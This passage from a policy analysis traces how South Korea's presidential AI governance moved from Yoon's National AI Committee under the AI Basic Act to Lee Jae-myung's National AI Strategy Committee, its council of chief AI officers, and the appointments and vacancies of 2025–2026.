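The committee could therefore work under an acting president. Choi may even have been more useful than Yoon on computing, since he also headed the finance ministry. But an acting president had less authority to settle arguments about long-term policy, and everyone knew that an election might soon replace him.

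This may be why the strategy did not appear on time. There is no sign that the committee published it by the end of March 2025, or at all before Lee replaced the committee. The February plan covered computing, models, training and a few uses of AI, which would have been large parts of a strategy. But in May 2025, Asia Business Daily's *Let Us Reinstate the Deputy Prime Minister for Science and Technology* still criticized the lack of a clear national strategy and a strong "control tower" for AI. In February 2026, the successor committee and the science ministry published an action plan for 2026 to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026).

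### The AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act, which the Assembly passed during the crisis on 26 December 2024, gave the National AI Committee a stronger legal position than Yoon's presidential decree had. The next president could easily repeal a decree, but abolishing a committee established by statute would require another Assembly vote.

Lawmakers had proposed the first version of the bill in July 2020, and the final text merged 19 bills, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024). The bill's prospects had looked uncertain in the autumn of 2024. The responsible Assembly committee, which the opposition controlled, was spending far more time on disputes over broadcasting, as MLex's *South Korea's AI ambitions face daunting hurdles* reported. But the ruling and opposition parties agreed on AI even while they were fighting over impeachment.

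Article 7 of the act establishes the committee and Article 8 sets out its functions. The president must chair it, and Shin & Kim explain that most members must come from the private sector so that industry can drive policy. The science minister draws up a national AI plan every three years. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, reads the law in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) as allowing the committee to set strategy, allocate resources and dictate changes in regulation. It wants the Assembly to remove the last of these powers. If ITIF's reading is right, the law gave the committee considerably more authority than Yoon's decree had.

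Yoon's committee never operated under the AI Framework Act. In September 2025, Lee's government repealed the decree that had established the committee, and the act did not come into force until 22 January 2026, according to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

### Safety and the complaint about industry

Yoon took up AI safety internationally before the National AI Committee existed. In May 2024 he hosted the AI Seoul Summit, whose declaration named safety, innovation and inclusivity as its three principles. Within the committee, Oh Hye-yeon's subcommittee was responsible for safety. A presidential official expected it to spend much of its time on deepfakes and fake news, which are serious problems but only a small part of AI safety. The National Security Office's consultative group, in which the committee had no seat, was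 responsible for misuse and loss of control.

The government set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2024 to study the risks of AI, and the AI Basic Act later gave it a legal basis. Under the act, the science minister, not the committee, is responsible for the institute, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The committee's computing plan listed the institute under disaster prevention, with 3.6 billion won in 2025 for working with other countries. One aim of this work was for South Korea, the United States and Britain to recognise one another's safety tests.

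MLex, a news service on regulation, reported on launch day that the government was putting industry first. Park answered at the launch that the government wanted development, safety and trust to advance together. He pointed to the upcoming safety institute and to the AI Basic Act, which would include measures against misuse. On copyright and privacy, he said the government would keep the core protections while changing rules that hindered innovation. A year later, MLex (2025) called the arrangement under Yoon "industry-centered", in contrast to Lee's broader approach.

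Both of Park's promises came true within three months, but MLex's description fits the committee's own work better than his answer does. At the launch, three of the committee's four main projects were greater computing capacity, more private investment and wider use of AI. The fourth combined safety with security and global leadership. The culture minister and the head of the privacy regulator, who might have been expected to defend existing protections, promised what a presidential official called "a very proactive approach" to reforming them, according to Asia Economy.

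## How Lee Jae-myung's government replaced these arrangements

Lee Jae-myung reorganized the presidential staff on 6 June 2025, his third day in office. He kept the post of policy chief and gave it to Kim Yong-beom, a former vice finance minister. He also added a senior secretary for AI and future planning. The new office would deal with the AI industry, advanced technology, population and the climate crisis, according to 비즈한국's *President Lee Jae-myung Appoints Policy Chief Kim Yong-beom and Senior Secretaries*.

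Lee gave one aide responsibility for AI, population and climate, which is an unusual combination. His chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, presented all three as matters of growth strategy and "future challenges", according to Asiae's *National Situation Room Expanded as Control Tower... New AI Secretary Established*. They are also long-term problems that no single ministry is responsible for, so Lee probably wanted one aide to handle issues that would outlast his five-year term.

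Neither account of Kang's briefing mentions the abolition of the post of senior secretary for science and technology that existed under Yoon. Lee's government seems to have ended that post by giving its work to the new senior secretary, who was responsible for science and technology from the start.

### The new office and its first head

By August 2026 the new office had secretaries for national AI policy, for science and technology research, for population policy, and for climate, environment and energy, according to iNews24 journalist 정종오. The AI and research jobs from Yoon's science office therefore continued under new names. Biotechnology and strategic technology no longer had their own secretaries on this list, though the senior secretary still advises the president on biotechnology.

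Under Yoon, one secretary in four handled AI, and the share is about the same now. The larger change is that the senior secretary's job title now includes AI. 정종오 worries that the emphasis on AI has gone too far. He thinks people treat the whole office as if it existed for AI, while basic research, the falling birth rate and climate change need attention, even though it will bring no quick political reward.

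Lee gave the post to Ha Jung-woo on 15 June. Ha had spent nine years leading AI research at Naver, where he oversaw development of its Korean large language model. He was a well-known advocate of "AI sovereignty", the idea that Korea needs its own AI rather than depending on foreign companies. He wanted the government to obtain AI chips and supply them to Korean firms, which would release their models for others to build on, according to The Korea Times (2025). Yoon's last plans had also promised chips and a national language model, so this was not a sharp break with them.

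Ha held the same rank as Park Sang-wook and, like him, reported to the policy chief. But Lee seems to have expected more of Ha. DigitalToday recalled the following spring that Kang had said the president wanted to give authority and responsibility to a private-sector expert who knew the field.

### The National AI Strategy Committee

Lee promised during his campaign to strengthen Yoon's National AI Committee and lead AI policy himself. On 2 September 2025, his cabinet approved a decree for a National AI Strategy Committee to replace it, and the decree took effect two days later. MLex's *South Korea approves creation of reorganized, strengthened AI committee* (2025) described the committee as new in theory but a replacement in practice. Some English-language newspapers call the new committee the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy.

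The table draws mainly on the comparison by Shin & Kim.

| | National AI Committee (2024) | National AI Strategy Committee (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | The president | The president |
| Members allowed | 45 | 50 |
| Vice-chairs | One | Three |
| Private-sector vice-chair | Part-time | Full-time |
| Members of ministerial rank | 10 | 13 |
| Ministers added | | Defence, health and welfare, environment, labour, small business |
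| Subjects | AI policy, research and investment, data centres, regulation | The same, plus national vision and long-term strategy, coordination between ministries, and checks on implementation and results |
| Council of chief AI officers | No | Yes |

Creating a full-time vice-chair post was probably the most useful change, because Lim Moon-young, the first to hold it, could spend his working week on the committee.

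The new seats for the labour and small business ministers also filled an obvious gap. Five ministers joined, but the number of minister-level members rose by only three, so some of the bodies represented earlier presumably lost their seats. The defence minister's seat is consistent with MLex's *South Korea enacts regulation on reorganized national AI strategy committee* (2025), which describes the decree as giving security a larger place.

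### The council of chief AI officers

The decree also created a council of chief AI officers that links the committee to the president's staff. Vice ministers serve as the chief AI officers of the ministries on the committee, and deputy mayors do the same for local governments. The president chooses the council's chair from among the committee's members. According to the committee's action plan, the chair is the AI Future Planning Secretary.

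Park Sang-wook had also served as both Yoon's senior science secretary and the old committee's secretary, but he had no standing council of vice ministers. If a project is late, his successor can ask a named official in the responsible ministry who is senior enough to do something about it.

The chair's authority is limited because a senior secretary ranks with a vice minister and so does not outrank the council's other members. A minister who objects can presumably take the matter to the policy chief or the president. The council also meets too rarely to manage daily work. It held its fifth meeting on 2 October 2026, about 13 months after the decree.

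However, the council may last longer than most presidential bodies. According to the action plan, the system of chief AI officers operates under the AI Basic Act, which only the National Assembly can change.

### A deputy prime minister for science

Lee's third change strengthened the science ministry. On 7 September 2025 the government announced that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, would also become deputy prime minister. South Korea had not had a deputy prime minister for science since 2008. The government abolished the equivalent post for social affairs, which left Bae and the finance minister as the only deputy prime ministers, according to Asiae's *Deputy Prime Minister for Science and Technology Reinstated After 17 Years* (2025). Bae also became one of the committee's vice-chairs.

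On 30 September 2025, the cabinet approved a reorganization that gave the science ministry a division for AI policy and the authority to direct other government bodies on the subject (MLex, *South Korea's science ministry upgraded to lead government AI policy*, 2025). The government also proposed a record R&D budget of 35.3 trillion won for 2026, up from 29.6 trillion in 2025.

Science ministers had much less influence under Yoon. In 2023, a senior presidential secretary was able to demand deep cuts to the science ministry's research budget. The science minister is now a deputy prime minister, which would make such a demand easier to resist, though the president could still overrule him.

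The government therefore had three AI coordinators. Bae could direct other ministries on AI, the senior secretary chaired meetings of their vice ministers, and the committee was formally responsible for coordinating all the ministries. Bae outranked the senior secretary, but the senior secretary worked in the president's office. A dispute between two ministries could in principle go to any of the three, and only the president clearly outranked them all.

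### Advisers who became officials

Lee's new arrangements relied on people who had advised Yoon, including Ha and Bae. Ha had sat on the Digital Platform Government Committee. Bae had served on the National AI Committee in 2024 while running LG AI Research, according to his official biography from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026).

Both men had been part-time advisers with company jobs, and Lee gave them full-time posts in government. The same experts had been recommending Korean models and more chips before the election, which may explain why AI policy changed less than the organizations responsible for it did.

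### The action plan and the computing centre

The new committee held its first meeting on 8 September 2025. It set deadlines of early October for the detailed rules under the AI Basic Act and November for a national action plan. It also decided to reopen bidding for a private partner to build the national AI computing centre, according to *South Korea launches reorganized AI committee to speed up sector's development* (Yoo, 2025).

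The centre was the main project Lee had inherited from Yoon's committee. Under the ministries' April 2025 timetable, the government was to finish assessing bids by August, set up the joint company by October and start work in November. Reopening the tender in September made those dates unrealistic. The project continued under Lee, and construction was starting by August 2026.

The committee did better with the action plan. Its subcommittees and task forces held about 100 meetings in three months, and it had a draft in November. It then briefed 330 organizations and took public comments before publishing the final version in February 2026. That was three months later than promised, but Yoon's committee never published a strategy.

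The plan contains 99 tasks and 326 recommendations. Each recommendation has an assigned ministry and a deadline. The science ministry leads 121 of them, more than a third, while the committee leads nine. Ministries were to complete 81 by the end of March 2026 and another 185 by the end of that year.

Some of the plan's targets are very ambitious. The science ministry is to open a national institute for superintelligence research by the end of 2026 and obtain at least 50,000 advanced GPUs by the end of 2028. The plan also gives security more attention than the old committee did. It makes ten recommendations to the National Intelligence Service, including one on the use of AI in chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

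### Two empty chairs

The people in charge of the plan began to leave when it was less than three months old. Lee accepted Ha's resignation on 28 April 2026, and the next day the ruling Democratic Party recruited Ha to run in a parliamentary by-election in Busan. On 6 May it recruited Lim to run in another in Gwangju. Both by-elections were held on 3 June, and Lim won while Ha lost.

Companies working on government AI projects were unhappy. An official at a cloud computing company told DigitalToday that Ha's decision was "extremely bewildering", since the national language model and the computing centre were both unfinished. Others were more sympathetic and thought Ha might have concluded that he could achieve more by passing laws than by working as an aide.

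Bae took over Lim's duties in mid-May while keeping his own, according to Asiae's *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee* (2026), a machine translation that gets his name wrong. He began by reviewing progress in the action plan's first quarter. The committee judged that 288 of the 326 recommendations were going as planned and 38 needed more work.

That is a good score, but not strong evidence of success. The 31 ministries and agencies in charge assessed themselves first, and the committee's own experts then reviewed the results. Three quarters of the recommendations were not yet due, so "as planned" often meant only that work had begun. The committee also reported that the government had distributed 13,000 GPUs, but the published breakdown adds up to 10,000.

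Nobody took over Ha's job in the same way. An industry official told DigitalToday that Bae could not fully replace a presidential aide. In June, *AI 수석에 AWS 이기혁 내정…李정부 'AI G3' 새 판 짠다* (장, 2026) reported that Lee had chosen a manager at Amazon's cloud computing business in Korea, but the appointment never happened. By 6 August the post had been empty for 100 days and people in the industry had stopped hearing rumours about candidates, according to *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다* (박, 2026).

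It is hard to say how much harm the vacancies did. The science ministry went ahead with the computing centre and launched "AI for All", a programme to give the whole population access to AI. Ha later credited Bae with keeping the committee's work moving, according to iNews24, but also said that tasks needing quick action had not advanced enough.

Work that involved several ministries was probably the most at risk from the leadership vacancies. For example, the committee was due to produce a plan by the end of June 2026 for dividing responsibility among the government's chief officers for AI, data and technology. At that point, the committee had no full-time head and the council of chief AI officers had lost its chair. It is unclear whether the committee met the deadline.

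### The appointments of August 2026

Lee filled both posts on 30 August, during a wider reshuffle. Ha returned as the committee's full-time vice-chair. Lee Hai-min, a member of parliament from the small Rebuilding Korea Party and a former Google employee, became senior secretary. Some translated articles spell her name Lee Hae-min, and *The Blue House Also Undergoes a Shake-up* (Hwang, 2026) wrongly describes her post as new. Kim Yong-beom stayed on as policy chief despite opposition calls for his removal over small investors' losses.

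The president also created a third post to oversee "megaprojects" and gave it to Lee Won-ju, an energy official, according to MLex's *South Korean president fills two vacant AI policy posts, creates third* (2026). The three megaprojects are in semiconductors, AI data centres and "physical AI" (AI that controls robots and other machines). With Lee Won-ju supervising them, Lee Hai-min could in theory concentrate on policy.

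Her work on the AI Basic Act and a law on AI data centres was useful for that. But her move took one of the few members with technical knowledge out of the Assembly while follow-up laws were still to come. 장 (2026) reports this concern from the industry in *李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*.

### Who does what

Several accounts of how the new team would divide its work followed the appointments, and they differ slightly. 장 expected the presidential office to coordinate ministries, the committee to develop long-term strategy and the science ministry to carry out projects.

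Ha described it differently the next day. He told reporters that the senior secretary's office was "clearly" a staff organization that would plan the national agenda and help ministries coordinate. According to iNews24's transcript, he called the committee an executing body that would lead projects too large for one ministry. Jie (2026), in *Korea's AI chief puts execution at heart of national AI push*, also reported that the presidential office would be responsible for long-term planning.

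If the committee runs projects, it is doing what Jang considered the science ministry's job. He warned that unclear boundaries could lead several bodies to review the same project and add steps to each decision. Ha had designed AI policy in the presidential office before moving to the committee, so his description of the job may have reflected what he wanted it to be as much as what the decree created.

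Ha named two ways for the committee to influence ministries. The government's annual evaluation of ministries now includes their work on AI, and the committee can give its opinion on AI spending. Both give ministries a reason to cooperate, which they largely lacked under Yoon's committee. But the budget ministry still drafts the budget, and the committee cannot veto AI spending.

### The committee's second year

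The committee reviewed its first year on 8 September 2026. Ha had already called the action plan the committee's main achievement, because it assigned the strategy's work to particular ministries and let the committee check on them. He now promised results that people would notice, such as better handling of taxes and citizens' enquiries, according to *국가AI전략위 2기, 기술·의제 등 글로벌 AI 핵심 공급망 박차* (박, 2026). The achievement so far was in planning, and Ha's promise was close to an admission that the public had not yet seen much benefit.

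He also planned to organize the committee around projects instead of subject-based subcommittees. The Digital Platform Government Committee had made a similar change in 2023. *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"* (안, 2026) reported that at the same event Ha called the years to 2030 a "golden time" for AI and stressed the need for consistent policy. Ha had left his post four months earlier to run for parliament.

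Lee Hai-min chaired the council of chief AI officers for the first time on 2 October. She said that barriers between ministries slowed good policies and promised to do more than listen to reports. By then, the council had begun to admit agencies whose heads held vice-ministerial rank, according to 박 (2026), in *이해민 AI수석 “부처 간 칸막이 없애야”…CAIO협의회 첫 주재*.

On 6 November the full committee met for the third time. It approved a framework for ministries to follow when drafting AI laws, as well as seven new task forces, according to 박 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*. Ha ran the meeting, although the president chairs the committee. Lee's committee took 14 months to reach its third meeting, compared with five for Yoon's. Counting only full meetings understates the new committee's activity, since a smaller steering committee does much of its regular work and had met 18 times by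 mid-May.

On 2 December, Ha, still vice-chair, launched another task force to work on cooperation with other countries and became its leader, according to 이 (2026) in *국가AI위, 글로벌 AI 전략협력 TF 출범…하정우 부위원장 리더 맡아 대외협력 가동*.
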